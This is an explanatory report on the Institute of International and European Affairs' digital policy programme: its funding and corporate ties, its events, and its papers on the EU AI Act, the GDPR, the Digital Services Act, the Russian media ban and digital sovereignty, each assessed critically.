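# The digital and cyber policy programme of the Institute of International and European Affairs

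## The institute, its digital researchers and how they work

The Institute of International and European Affairs (IIEA) is a think tank in Dublin that studies what European and world affairs mean for Ireland. It is funded by membership fees, grants and sponsorship, and it mainly hosts talks and publishes papers. One of its research programmes covers digital policy, especially the European Union's laws on artificial intelligence, personal data and online platforms. The programme is small, with one researcher, one chair, about ten events and four papers in 2024.

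Brendan Halligan, a former general secretary of the Irish Labour Party, led the founding of the institute in 1991 as the Institute of European Affairs. Four years earlier, Ireland's Supreme Court had ruled in the Crotty case that the state could not ratify the Single European Act (a major revision of the European treaties) without a referendum. Tony Brown, who wrote a history of the institute, argues that the referendum campaign had weak arguments, that turnout was low, and that the founders wanted a better-informed debate. The institute added "International" to its name in 2007.

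The IIEA is a registered charity and takes no positions. According to its *Governance* page, it "expresses no corporate views of its own", and the views in a paper or speech belong to the person who wrote or gave it. For example, its researcher and guests make their own arguments about European AI law, but the institute has no position on it.

Alex White, a barrister and Ireland's communications minister from 2014 to 2016 according to the IIEA's *Alex White* profile, became Director General in January 2023. His term has since ended. Orlaigh Quinn, a board member and formerly the top civil servant at the Department of Enterprise, became interim Director General on 1 July 2026, the IIEA announced. The board had eleven directors in late 2025. According to the IIEA's *Feargal O'Rourke* profile, its chairperson spent most of his 37 years at the accountancy firm PwC working on foreign investment,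 chiefly by US West Coast companies setting up in Ireland and Europe. He also chairs the IDA, the state agency that works to attract such investors. The IIEA's *Leo Varadkar* profile lists the former Taoiseach (prime minister) as another director.

### Money and members

The institute took in €1.83 million in 2024, according to the IIEA's *Annual Report 2024*, published in October 2025. Its income in 2016 was €1.12 million. Subscriptions brought in €946,000 of the 2024 total, a little over half. The Department of Foreign Affairs paid €250,000 for a project on the future of Europe, and an EU operating grant for core running costs supplied €245,000. Most of the rest came from other projects.

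Staff account for 77% of the institute's spending, and it ended 2024 with a deficit of €74,951. The EU has not renewed its operating grant for 2026, a loss equal to about 13% of 2024 income. The directors expect other projects to make up the difference. In the IIEA's *Statement of Strategy 2026-2030*, from September 2026, the leadership concedes that uncertain funding makes long-term planning hard.

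The institute's 2024 list of corporate members includes Microsoft Ireland, OpenAI, Vodafone Ireland and Sky Ireland. There are two further membership tiers, platinum and foundation. Coimisiún na Meán (the media regulator), ComReg (telecoms) and the CCPC (competition and consumer protection), which regulate such companies, also pay for membership. Companies with business before these regulators are presumably paying partly for the chance to meet them. The IIEA advertises the opportunity to engage with "peers, policy-makers" and experts.

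The IIEA names Amazon and Apple among its partners and project supporters for 2024. Apple supported a digital policy event that the institute held in Brussels that year with the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank based there. The event had two panels, one on the geopolitics of privacy and one on how to make better regulation, and the project also produced two papers. The annual report does not give their titles where it describes the project, but its publications list includes two papers by the institute's digital researcher on those subjects, dated 20 November and 6 December 2024. If these are the project's papers, half of the programme's papers that year came from a project that Apple supported.

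The IIEA divides its output into grant-aided work, sponsored work and work it generates in-house, and it states that sponsored work involves "an agreement as to content". It does not publish its agreement with Apple or the sum. None of this shows that Apple shaped the conclusions, and agreeing on a topic is very different from agreeing on an argument. But Apple has a large commercial stake in EU privacy and platform rules, so readers should know that it supported those two papers. The institute's leadership lists among its challenges a perception that it is "overly linked to government, overly linked to corporate interests", and promises a code of conduct and more in-house work that does not depend on sponsors.

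### The Digital Future Group

The institute calls its digital strand the Digital Future Group on its website and the digital policy programme in its annual report, where a photo caption also uses "Digital Working Group". The institute has long had working groups, made up of volunteers with expertise in a field who help staff choose events and publications. The IIEA does not publish a list of the digital group's members.

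According to the IIEA's *Digital* page, the group focuses mainly on regulation under the European Commission's pledge to make "Europe fit for the digital age", a slogan from the Commission's 2019–2024 term. It also follows the policy consequences of technology trends such as 5G, artificial intelligence and blockchain, and treats digital governance and data protection as core themes. In the new strategy, the leadership groups digital policy with trade, banking and pharma under "economics and regulatory", which fits a programme that has mostly dealt with rules and markets.

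Four EU laws come up again and again in this work:

- The AI Act, from 2024, sets duties for artificial intelligence according to the risk of each use.
- The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs what organisations may do with personal data.
- The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets out how online platforms must handle illegal content and other risks.
- The Digital Markets Act (DMA) limits how the largest platforms may use their market power.

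Seamus Allen, Senior Researcher for Digital Policy, does the programme's research. He previously worked on consumer protection policy at the Central Bank of Ireland. The IIEA's *Seamus Allen* profile lists a master's in international public policy from University College Cork and a bachelor's degree in politics and history. His research covers how laws fit together, whom they burden and how they affect free expression, which matches his training as a policy analyst. In 2024 he also chaired the institute's democracy programme and was one of two researchers on disability policy.

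Joyce O'Connor chaired the digital programme in 2024, the latest year for which the IIEA names a chair. The annual report credits Allen with three digital papers that year and names no author for a fourth, on workforce skills. The IIEA names no other digital researcher for 2024. Earlier authors are harder to trace because the programme page doesn't name authors.

### Formats, and who gets in

The programme mostly hosts talks by one invited expert. Of the 56 events on its page, 32 have a single named speaker, often an official who is drafting or enforcing a law. Lucilla Sioli, who headed the Commission's AI Office, spoke about enforcing the AI Act, and Helen Dixon, then Ireland's Data Protection Commissioner, looked back on five years of the GDPR. Another 15 are panels, where several people with different stakes discuss one question. The format of the other nine is unclear from their short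 descriptions.

Some of the institute's events take place only online, as webinars. Others are hybrid, with an audience in the building on North Great George's Street and an online stream. The institute reports that hybrid events became more popular in 2024. Recordings go on YouTube, where they drew about 144,000 views that year across all subjects. The podcast, *IIEA Talks*, mostly carries the same material. One episode is a panel on sustainable aviation, and a more recent one is a new-year discussion of the economy. The podcast has a smaller audience, with about 35,000 listens in 2024 across Spotify, Apple Podcasts and SoundCloud.

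The institute's written work ranges from research papers to blog posts, explainers and what the strategy calls "rapid briefs". In a research paper, a named author must build and defend an argument. Briefs and explainers mostly summarise a proposal's contents and current status for members. The institute also writes reports on conferences and series of events.

Non-members can see much of this. The institute posts papers on its website, and readers downloaded 5,102 publications in 2024, more than twice the 2023 figure. The treasurer describes events as being for members "and, on many occasions, the wider public", but the IIEA does not mark which of its digital events were open to the public. Only members get the sector roundtables, the weekly digest, and the lunches before events, which follow the Chatham House Rule (guests may repeat what they hear but not who said it). The *IIEA Insights*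 series has a live session for members and an edited podcast for everybody.

### What the programme page lists

As of 5 December 2026, the IIEA listed 11 publications, 56 events and one blog post on its digital page. The oldest event is a webinar on privacy during the Covid-19 pandemic, so the list covers six years or more. The table sorts the events by main subject. Some events could go in either of two rows (such as a talk on the Cloud and AI Development Act, listed under infrastructure), so a difference of one or two events between rows means little.

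| Main subject | Events | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 10 | Enforcing the AI Act; Ireland's AI strategy |
| Platforms, speech and media | 10 | First review of the DSA; the DMA and startups |
| EU–US and global digital policy | 7 | Anu Bradford on "digital empires"; the UN's Global Digital Compact |
| Security, networks, cloud and chips | 7 | Ireland's cybersecurity challenges; the European Chips Act |
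| Single market, small firms and general EU digital policy | 7 | Small firms' views of EU rules; coherence of digital policy |
| Data protection and data flows | 6 | Five years of the GDPR; transatlantic transfers |
| Skills, work and social effects | 5 | Mental health; remote working |
| Consumer protection | 4 | The Digital Fairness Act; vulnerable consumers |
| **Total** | **56** | |

The three technologies in the mission statement are AI, 5G and blockchain. AI has as many events as any other topic, but no event or paper mentions 5G or blockchain in its title or description. The statement was probably written around 2020 and never revised.

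The list runs from newest to oldest, so it roughly shows how interests have changed. Four of the seven events on security, networks, cloud and chips are among the ten newest. Data protection has become less prominent, even though the statement calls it a core theme. The most recent event mainly about it is the 2024 one in Brussels, and the page lists 17 newer events.

The programme mostly holds events, about five for every paper it publishes. Its staffing largely explains this, since one researcher can host a Commission official to discuss a law in far less time than it takes to write a paper on it. On AI, the programme's page lists ten events but only one paper with AI as its main subject. That paper is about the Commission's 2020 White Paper, the consultation document that preceded the AI Act, so readers looking for the programme's view of the current Act will mostly find recordings of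 other people's views. The papers focus more on other subjects: three are about digital sovereignty and competitiveness, including Allen's *The Misaligned Compass*, three about data and privacy, two about speech, and two about Ireland's skills and digital economy.

The five-to-one figure is too high, though, because the page is incomplete. In its annual report, the IIEA describes ten digital events from 2024, but the page lists only six. The missing events include talks by the Cambridge psychologist Amy Orben on adolescents' mental health and by Susie Alegre on AI and human rights. The page also lists only two of that year's four digital papers, omitting Allen's papers on regulation-making and on censorship risks in the DSA. The ratio for 2024 was therefore ten events to four papers, or 2.5 to one. For the institute as a whole it was 158 events to 46 publications, about 3.4 to one, and the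 IIEA (2026) gives 157 and 40 for 2025. In 2024, the only year that can be checked, the digital programme published more per event than the institute as a whole, which is the opposite of what its page suggests. One year is limited evidence, and two of the four papers probably had Apple's support.

More recent work is also missing from this page, including the institute's overview of EU digital policy for 2025 and 2026, which is elsewhere on its website. A talk on cyber security and European autonomy appears only on the institute's separate *Europe's Digital Future* page, which belongs to a project with other think tanks. Other programmes have covered some digital subjects. In 2024 the security and defence programme hosted a talk on AI and influence operations, and the institute's network for young professionals heard from Patricia Scanlon, Ireland's first AI ambassador.

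## Work on AI regulation, data protection and online platforms

The programme's papers on regulation mostly assess laws that were new or still in draft, and several of the papers are now out of date. The earliest, on AI and data, date from 2020 and largely support the Commission's plans. Seamus Allen's later papers on online speech are far more critical and contain the programme's most developed arguments about regulation.

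### Artificial intelligence

The European Commission published its White Paper on AI in February 2020, more than a year before it proposed the AI Act. The IIEA's *An Intelligent Trust?*, published in April 2020, mainly assessed whether the Commission had a sensible way of deciding which AI to regulate. The Commission proposed new rules for AI that was used in a risky sector, such as healthcare or energy, and in a way likely to create significant risks. An entertainment system in a hospital would meet the first condition but not the second, so it would face no new rules. A few uses, including recruitment, would always count as high-risk.

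The author liked the principle but thought two categories were too few, because medium-risk systems would face either all of the new rules or none. The test also ignored context. The Commission gave appointment scheduling as an example of a low-risk use, but a scheduling error could seriously harm a critically ill patient who needs regular check-ups. And because the Commission defined risk as harm to a person or company, it left out harms to society, such as political polarisation from targeted advertising.

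The author also worried that the White Paper could deter useful AI because it had no standard for judging emergencies in which every option hurts someone, such as those a self-driving car may face. Developers who feared liability might then hold back systems that were safer than humans. The author recommended creating such a standard, and suggested that some requirements, such as broad training data, should apply to all AI.

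The AI Act of 2024 dealt with some of this. It has more than two categories, banning some practices, putting detailed duties on high-risk uses, and requiring only disclosure for others, such as most chatbots. It also lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, which the White Paper had treated as an exception.

For the Act itself, the institute's best guide is a blog post, the IIEA's *The Transition to a New Digital Policy Agenda*, written after 19 November 2025. It sets out five areas in which high-risk systems must meet requirements:

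- **Data:** datasets must be suitable, of good quality and representative of the people the system will affect.
- **Records:** the system must keep records of its functioning throughout its life.
- **Transparency:** the organisations using the system must be able to interpret how it operates.
- **Human oversight:** people must be able to supervise it.
- **Accuracy and security:** it must be accurate, robust and secure.

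These are close to the five requirements in the White Paper. Developers must also put the system through a conformity assessment (a check that it meets the rules) before selling it, and again after any substantial modification. The repeat check matters because AI systems can change after approval, a problem the 2020 briefing discussed. Public services must assess the risks to human rights before deploying some of these systems.

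The post is out of date on timing. It describes a delay to the high-risk duties as a proposal, with "ongoing uncertainty" about the dates. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which made the delay law, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of those duties were due to start. It postponed the duties for stand-alone uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, to December 2027, 16 months later than the 2024 law required. AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, has a separate timetable.

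The post also covers liability. The Commission withdrew its planned AI Liability Directive, although the IIEA notes that debate continues and could bring it back. A revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, so people can seek compensation from the producer of a defective system. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law.

The programme has covered enforcement mainly through invited speakers. In *Enforcing the Artificial Intelligence Act*, a talk released as a podcast in February 2025, Lucilla Sioli explained how the Commission's AI Office can help regulators in different sectors and countries work together coherently. In *The AI Act and Europe's Competitiveness*, Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, discussed what he saw as the Act's strengths and weaknesses. The institute's summaries give the speakers' topics but not their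 conclusions, so readers will need the recording for Zenner's assessment.

Two other panels looked at Ireland. At the IIEA's *Artificial Intelligence*, Sioli and Dragoș Tudorache, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, discussed compliance and foreign investment with business speakers. *Getting Ireland AI-Ready*, held with a network of Irish economic regulators, covered supervision of the Act among other subjects. The government has since drafted a law for this supervision, the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026. It provides for an AI Office of Ireland to oversee compliance, according to *Irish law for enforcing the EU AI Act set to be finalised*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

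Two computer scientists gave more general talks. According to the IIEA, Ernest Davis challenged misperceptions about AI and gave a realistic account of its accomplishments and risks, while Michael Wooldridge discussed its social implications and risks. The order of the events list suggests that Davis spoke in 2022 and Wooldridge in 2023, so both talks would predate several generations of AI models.

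No title or description on the programme's page mentions severe risks from the most capable AI models, such as help with building biological weapons or loss of human control. Davis and Wooldridge may have touched on these, but the descriptions mention risk only in general terms. The blog post also omits the AI Act's rules for such models. Since August 2025, their developers have had to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and Sioli's office is responsible for enforcing those duties. The omission is serious in a guide to the Act, especially one from an institute whose corporate members include OpenAI. A more recent event, on AI and the Irish Presidency, was about adoption and growth.

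### Data protection

The Commission also published a data strategy in February 2020. It believed most data produced in Europe went unused and wanted companies and public bodies to share more data. *Finding a European Way* (Allen, 2020) examined whether the strategy could achieve this while protecting privacy.

Companies may not share data because they gain nothing from it, it could help a competitor, the law is unclear or their data formats don't match. Small firms can also struggle to get fair terms from large ones. The Commission's answer was a set of "data spaces", in which organisations exchange data under common rules and in compatible formats. Contributors would get something in return, such as other members' data or licence fees. The health data space, for example, would let a doctor in one country read the records of a patient from another. The Commission hoped for €4–6 billion of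 investment from the EU, member states and industry.

Allen supported most of this, especially the common formats, but he wanted more detail on the incentives and was unsure they would be strong enough. He accepted the most controversial idea, compulsory sharing, as a last resort where competition law cannot fix a market failure. He also welcomed plans to make existing rights easier to use. Under the GDPR, people can ask a company to transfer their data to another provider, but in practice the process is burdensome.

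The paper is more useful as a guide to the strategy than as an assessment of it. Of its 25 endnotes, 23 cite the strategy, and Allen doesn't examine whether earlier attempts at data sharing had worked. The EU has since passed the Data Governance Act and the Data Act to encourage sharing. In November 2025 the Commission followed them with a Data Union Strategy, which prioritises data for training AI, according to the IIEA's overview.

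In *The Geopolitics of Privacy Policy*, which the IIEA published in late 2024, Allen describes how privacy became a subject of trade and diplomatic disputes. The best-known case is the transfer of personal data to the United States. The EU's top court struck down two successive transfer arrangements, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of US surveillance, and thousands of companies had to find another legal basis for their transfers. Allen proposes steps to limit the unintended damage from privacy disputes and to help the EU promote privacy abroad, but the institute's summary does not name them.

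The IIEA confirms that this paper came from the project Apple supported, and says the money helped bring the participating think tanks together.

The biggest current question in data protection is whether to narrow the GDPR. In November 2025, as another part of the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data so that information would count as personal only for an organisation that could realistically identify the person. If a hospital replaced patients' names with codes and sent the records to a research company that had no key, the records would still be personal data for the hospital but might not be for the company. The company could then use them without following the GDPR. Supporters argue that the change would remove pointless burdens, while opponents fear that people would lose protection for data that somebody could still trace back to them.

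The July 2026 law covered only the AI part of the package, so it did not change this definition. The GDPR changes are in a separate proposal, which the European Parliament and the Council must both agree to. Irish officials chair the Council's work on it during the Irish Presidency. The IIEA's overview calls these changes "perhaps most controversial" but gives them one sentence. The programme's page lists no paper or event mainly about them, although Ireland's regulator supervises many of the largest technology companies under the GDPR.

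### Russian media and the right to information

On 1 March 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, EU governments banned the distribution of RT and Sputnik, two Russian state outlets. They had added eleven more by June 2023. In *Censorship and Foreign Propaganda in the European Union* (2023), Allen examined what the ban, Council Regulation 2022/350, meant for Europeans' right to access information. He concluded that it gave governments an unprecedented power of censorship with few safeguards.

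The Council of the EU, where national governments sit, can ban an outlet for the "manipulation and distortion of facts", a phrase that the regulation does not define. The Council had to adopt the regulation unanimously, but a Commission spokesperson told Allen that it needs only a qualified majority to add an outlet. A country could therefore lose access to an outlet that its own government wanted to keep. The ban covers everything an outlet publishes, including accurate reports. Under the Commission's guidance, other journalists may quote banned material only in reports about the ban itself, so a newspaper might be unable to show readers a false story to debunk it.

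Allen points out that the governments of Hungary, Poland and Slovenia had justified crackdowns on their own media in similar language, and that all three had votes in the Council. He suggests defining "distortion", involving the European Parliament and independent regulators, and banning only content that distorts facts or concerns the war. Norway and Switzerland adopted most of the EU's sanctions but rejected this one as disproportionate. Irene Khan, the UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, called the sanction "not necessary" at an IIEA event.

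There is also a good case for the ban. *Defending Democracy*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, presents such sanctions as a legitimate defence against the Kremlin's war propaganda, while accepting that they are contentious. RT and Sputnik are tools of a government that is waging war in Europe, so banning them is different from closing an independent newspaper. Allen accepts that censorship may be justified in a crisis, and objects mainly that this power has so few limits.

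The EU's General Court has ruled for the Council twice. In July 2022 it dismissed a challenge by RT France. The judges examined the channel's output, found enough evidence of propaganda, and held that the ban was proportionate, partly because it was temporary and staff could still carry out research and interviews. Allen drew the opposite conclusion from that freedom, arguing that the EU was restricting the audience more than the propagandists. In March 2025 the court also dismissed a case by three Dutch companies, which Allen had described as pending and Bogdanova (2025) analysed in *EU Sanctions against Disinformation and War Propaganda*.

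The first ruling weakens Allen's claims that the courts have limited scope to review such bans and that the Council needs no evidence. It came out 16 months before his paper, which does not mention it. But Allen expressly set legality aside, and a lawful power can still be too broad. His proposals for a clear definition and a narrower ban still seem sensible.

### Hate speech and the Digital Services Act

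Ireland's main law on hate speech dates from 1989, before most people had heard of the internet, and it has led to few convictions. In 2021 the justice minister published the outline of a new bill. According to the Oireachtas (2022), the Irish parliament, the bill would update the hate speech offences and create aggravated forms of some existing crimes, such as an assault motivated by hatred.

In the IIEA's *Regulating Hate Speech*, Allen (2022) examined how an Irish hate speech offence would interact with the DSA. What counts as illegal content under the DSA depends partly on national law, so a broadly worded offence in Ireland can lead platforms to remove more posts. Allen warned that these could include legitimate posts, even ones that oppose hatred. For example, an automated filter might delete a post that quotes a racist insult in order to condemn it.

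Elon Musk and Fox News later joined the bill's critics. In *Some criticism of the hate offences bill has been hysterical* (2023), an Irish Times columnist disliked their tone but still wanted a "sanity check", partly because the DSA had arrived after the bill's first consultation in 2019. In September 2024 the minister, Helen McEntee, dropped the new offences of incitement to hatred. Gript, an Irish outlet hostile to the bill, reported that she had been forced to remove most of the bill's speech-related parts. The rest became the Criminal Justice (Hate Offences) Act 2024, which provides for heavier sentences when hatred motivates a crime. The combination Allen had warned about therefore never took effect, though the 1989 law remains and the DSA applies to that too.

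Allen returned to the subject in December 2024 in *The Digital Services Act*, arguing that the DSA pushes platforms to remove too much, whichever country's speech laws are involved. His strongest argument is about who can complain. Any number of people can report a disputed post and appeal if the platform leaves it up, but generally only the person who posted it can appeal its removal, and many won't bother, so removing it is less work for the platform. Organisations with "trusted flagger" status also get priority when they report illegal content, but nobody has a matching role in finding posts that platforms removed by mistake.

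Platforms can also avoid hard legal questions by writing broader rules of their own. Allen notes that 99.8% of the largest platforms' actions against content are based on their terms and conditions. Users can argue that a post did not break those terms, but they cannot use the DSA to challenge the terms themselves. The largest platforms must also reduce "negative effects on civic discourse", a requirement Allen considers so vague that companies and the Commission could apply it according to their own politics.

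His last concern is especially relevant to Ireland, where many large platforms have their European headquarters. The DSA covers nearly all national laws, including repressive ones, so Ireland's media regulator might have to make a platform in Dublin enforce Hungary's law against "LGBT propaganda". The DSA excludes national laws that conflict with EU law, but Allen finds no procedure for deciding whether a law conflicts.

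He makes six recommendations:

1. Appoint "trusted reviewers" to look for content that platforms have wrongly removed.
2. Give platforms more time for complex cases, and penalise them for rushing.
3. Let people who want to read a post challenge its removal, even if they did not write it.
4. Let users of the largest platforms challenge terms that severely restrict speech.
5. Define the systemic risks precisely, and make changes to recommendation algorithms open to challenge.
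6. Create an emergency brake so that regulators can exempt platforms from enforcing anti-democratic laws.

The Commission rejects the charge of censorship. Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, said in March 2025 that the EU and national regulators "have no power to moderate content" under the DSA, according to the encyclopedia article *Censorship in the European Union*. This only partly answers Allen, who mostly worries about what companies will do to avoid fines. The DSA also gives users rights that many lacked before, including an explanation when a platform removes their post and a way to appeal. It requires platforms to stop processing reports from people who often send clearly baseless ones, which should limit organised campaigns against a post.

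Alkiviadou (2025), in *Moderating Hate or Moderating Rights*, shares the concern about leaving such decisions to private companies. Her support is not entirely independent, because she works at The Future of Free Speech, a research centre led by Jacob Mchangama, who has spoken at the IIEA and whose book Allen cites. Allen argues from the text of the law and from earlier cases of overreach, but gives no figures showing that wrongful removals rose after the DSA took effect. The imbalance in who can appeal is real, but its effect on what people can read is unproven, and trusted reviewers would be an inexpensive way to test it.

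The programme's events cover a wider range of views than these papers. Mchangama and Jillian York of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, spoke about threats to free speech, while the disinformation researcher Nina Jankowicz discussed how democracies can respond to false information. An expert panel reviewed the DSA's early implementation. The IIEA lists events on the DMA but no paper. Andreas Schwab, who led the Parliament's work on the law, explained how it had developed, and a Commission official described the opportunities it might create for European startups.

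According to the IIEA's overview, the Commission plans to use the DSA against foreign information campaigns and is considering action on addictive design. The planned Digital Fairness Act would target "dark patterns", such as a subscription that takes one click to start and ten to cancel. The DSA, the DMA and the GDPR already cover some of these practices, and the overview warns that a fourth law could cause confusion unless the Commission drafts it carefully.

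## Work on digital sovereignty and competitiveness

The programme's papers on digital sovereignty examine how far dependence on foreign technology limits Europe's choices. European rules on data and online speech have little effect unless Europe can enforce them, and the United States has threatened tariffs and sanctions over some of them. The most substantial paper, Seamus Allen's *The Misaligned Compass*, argues that the EU could carry out its whole plan for the digital economy and still be neither sovereign nor competitive.

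### From Irish competitiveness to European sovereignty

The Digital Future Group was already active in 2008, when it focused on Ireland's economy. A group of Irish executives in Silicon Valley had warned that people no longer mentioned Ireland among the top five countries in the digital sector. For *The Next Leap*, Ryan (2008) asked companies, researchers and public bodies what the government should do. They all wanted cheap, fast broadband, and nearly all ranked education next. Ryan took broadband as a starting point and turned to education. One problem he listed was that almost a third of the primary pupils whom school inspectors surveyed could not connect to the internet or print a document.

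He recommended a digital curriculum from primary school, extra marks for relevant subjects in the Leaving Certificate (Ireland's final school exam) and a national pool of venture capital. The managing director of Microsoft Ireland chaired the group at the time and wrote the report's foreword.

By 2021 the programme had turned to Europe. Allen (2021), in *European Sovereignty in the Digital Age*, found that policymakers used "digital sovereignty" to mean three different things:

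- building up Europe's own digital industries and infrastructure
- being able to set and enforce European rules online
- protecting older functions of the state, such as elections and taxation, from digital threats

Allen mapped the debate without taking a side. He found that most governments wanted both more sovereignty and an open market. He thought deliberate protectionism was unlikely, but warned that strict rules could have a similar effect by accident. For example, after the 2020 court ruling on data transfers to the US, there was talk of companies suspending services in Europe, which neither side had intended. He wrote that Ireland would be among the countries worst hit if digital relations with the US broke down.

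A joint report with authors from Denmark, Estonia, the Netherlands and Sweden followed a week later. According to the IIEA, the Danish author described Denmark as sceptical of the whole concept, and the Swedish author stressed openness. The Dutch author described the Dutch government as shaping EU digital policy. In the Irish chapter, Allen noted that the idea had received little attention in Ireland's public debate.

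Google supported the project behind both reports, and their emphasis on openness suits the company. Many governments held the same view, however, and Allen quotes their joint letters at length. The project's events included two on transatlantic relations. In the IIEA's summaries, Carl Bildt, a former Swedish prime minister, describes Europe as choosing between digital sovereignty and a deeper partnership with the US, while the economist Fredrik Erixon recommends working with like-minded countries instead of protectionism.

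### Dating *The Misaligned Compass*

Allen's later paper has no date, but he probably finished it in late November or December 2025. He discusses a summit on digital sovereignty held in Berlin on 18 November 2025. He also describes US sanctions on European officials as only a threat, but Zach Meyers (2026), in *Can digital sovereignty and European competitiveness be aligned?*, reported in January that the US had restricted travel by Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner.

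He examines four parts of the EU's plan: public investment in technology, a more complete single market, lighter regulation, and support for European "champions" (large European technology companies). He sees some merit in all four, but criticises the Commission for caring too much about size and hype and too little about quality.

### Public money and AI

The Commission has pledged €50 billion for its InvestAI programme and another €1 billion to promote AI in eleven sectors. Allen accepts that Europe needs large investments but doubts that officials will choose them well. European governments and the Commission have already spent heavily on search engines, cloud computing and blockchain, with disappointing results. He also cites a €387,000 virtual world in which the EU held a party that hardly anyone attended.

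Meyers (2025) argues in *Can the EU reconcile digital sovereignty and economic competitiveness?* that arbitrary targets are part of the problem. The EU wants to make 20% of the world's semiconductors by 2030, although it has only 5.6% of the world's people. Population is a poor yardstick, since Taiwan makes a large share of the world's chips with a tiny share of its people. Better evidence comes from the EU's own auditors, who told the Commission to "urgently carry out a reality check" on its chip strategy. Meyers notes that the EU will probably do no better than keep its current share of about 8%.

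Another target is for 75% of businesses to use AI, cloud computing or big data by 2030. A business counts towards this whether or not the technology improves its work. The Commission also promotes an "AI first policy", under which organisations consider AI as a possible solution whenever they make strategic decisions. Allen wants guidelines that direct money towards clear social benefits or long-term capabilities, such as research and skills in areas where Europe lags. Allen also wants the guidelines to allow for some risky projects failing.

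He supports this case by claiming that evidence of an AI bubble is growing and that people have grossly exaggerated what AI can do in many sectors. Both claims have held up poorly, as AI systems have become far more capable since he wrote and the leading AI companies' revenue has grown quickly.

Customers would be unlikely to keep spending more on something useless, so this growth makes the comparison with past fads such as the metaverse much weaker. It does not rule out a bubble, because investors can still overpay for shares in a fast-growing industry. Some of Allen's sources were also old when he wrote. He cites a 2018 book on AI's limits, a 2019 book on the need for different approaches and Ernest Davis's talk at the institute, all of which probably predate ChatGPT.

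A weaker version of his claim is easier to defend. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will change more slowly and so determine how quickly AI has effects. If they are right, a company could buy an excellent AI system and gain little from it for years because nobody has reorganised the work around it.

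Allen's case for spending public money more carefully does not depend on AI being overhyped, because governments can also waste money on a technology that works, by backing the wrong projects or by paying companies for something they would have bought anyway. There is little evidence yet on how effective the new AI funding will be, partly because the EU has been slow to spend it. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the plan for seven AI "gigafactories" (very large data centres) was still held up by a dispute over the next EU budget.

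The institute has since held an event on the policy Allen criticises. The IIEA's *Harnessing AI for Growth and Competitiveness* (2026) announced a panel in Brussels on 30 September about how Ireland's Presidency could promote AI "uptake, adoption, and innovation". Microsoft co-organised the event, hosted it in its office and provided the opening speaker. The panel was to include Lucilla Sioli of the Commission's AI Office, Meyers and a government affairs executive from the German software company SAP.

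The announcement presents wider use of AI as a way to raise productivity and does not mention sovereignty. Allen would first ask what the AI is for and who controls it. The institute takes no positions, so these views can differ without contradiction, but a company that sells AI had an obvious interest in the topic. The advertised panel of an official, a software company and a think-tank researcher also left out the sceptical view the institute's own researcher had published less than a year earlier.

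### The size of the market

Allen thinks the American and Chinese markets are less unified than Europeans often suggest. Many people blame Europe's weakness in technology on its companies facing different rules in each country, while American and Chinese rivals grow in one huge home market. But twenty US states have their own privacy laws. Chinese provinces protect local companies, and the *hukou* system of household registration restricts where workers can settle. Allen quotes the political scientists Matthias Matthijs and Craig Parsons, who argued in 2022 that the EU regulates trade between its members more uniformly than the US does.

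He also argues that a large home market is neither necessary nor sufficient for success. Taiwan, South Korea and Singapore have far smaller populations than the EU but are leaders in digital technology. Singapore, Switzerland and Denmark took the top three places, ahead of the US, in a 2024 ranking of digital competitiveness by IMD, a Swiss business school.

These examples show that small countries can do well, but they are weaker evidence on whether barriers inside Europe hold companies back. Denmark is already in the single market, and the largest Taiwanese and South Korean technology companies sell worldwide. *Building One Europe, One Market* (2026), a study from Finland's public innovation fund, Sitra, sets out measures to remove bottlenecks in the digital single market. It builds on reports by former Italian prime ministers Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi, who argued that a deeper market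 would make Europe more competitive and less dependent.

Allen is more persuasive about the costs of common rules. The Commission often justifies a new EU law by predicting that it will help small firms trade across borders, but only 26% of small and medium-sized firms export. The others may have to follow new rules and get nothing in return. (The young technology companies that Europe most wants to grow are probably among the exporters, so the average firm is not the best guide to them.)

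Different national rules also let governments learn from one another. California's limits on car pollution spread to other US states, and China tested market reforms in Shenzhen before using them more widely. Allen recommends that the EU estimate the costs of harmonising rules as well as the benefits, which supporters of a deeper single market could also accept.

### Deregulation and European champions

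Allen welcomes the removal of pointless rules but doubts that regulation explains why Europe is behind. He writes that China arguably regulates its digital economy more heavily than the EU does, and that many of today's large American technology companies expanded across Europe while they were still fairly small. The second example is weak because most of those companies grew large before the GDPR and the later digital laws applied.

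He also points out that some rules, such as the Digital Markets Act and the GDPR's right to move data between providers, help smaller companies compete. Some lawyers thought the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission has withdrawn, would have protected small AI companies from bearing an unfair share of liability.

European champions could bring their own problems. Finland relied heavily on Nokia, which at its peak produced 20% of the country's exports, and some blame that reliance for the stagnation after Nokia's phones became outdated. The economist Thomas Philippon argues that the EU has benefited from having more competition and fewer dominant companies than the US. European companies can also threaten European values. Allen's examples are the British political consultancy Cambridge Analytica and the spyware company Intellexa. He warns that Europe could become less sovereign if governments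 treated such companies leniently because they were European.

This is a good argument for regulating European companies properly, but it understates how much ownership matters. Allen himself mentions reports that US sanctions led Microsoft to block the account of an official at the International Criminal Court. Kitson (2026) points out in *The Dublin Declaration says there's safety in independence* that US law can also force American providers to hand over data wherever they store it. Storing data with them in Dublin therefore doesn't protect it from the US government. A European cloud company might treat its customers' data badly, but the US government would find it much harder to make that company cut off a European ministry.

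### Deciding what sovereignty requires

Allen considers Europe digitally sovereign if it can enforce its values and policies online and stop digital technologies from undermining them. This definition covers the second and third meanings from his 2021 paper and leaves out the first, building up European industry. He wants to keep competitiveness separate from sovereignty because otherwise any industry that wants public money can describe itself as essential to it.

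That has already happened to some extent. Officials have applied the word to the metaverse and to many uses of AI where Allen sees no clear risk. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, suffered from similar confusion. Its former chief executive said everybody was "projecting" their own hopes for digital sovereignty onto it, according to the Bennett School (2025) at Cambridge.

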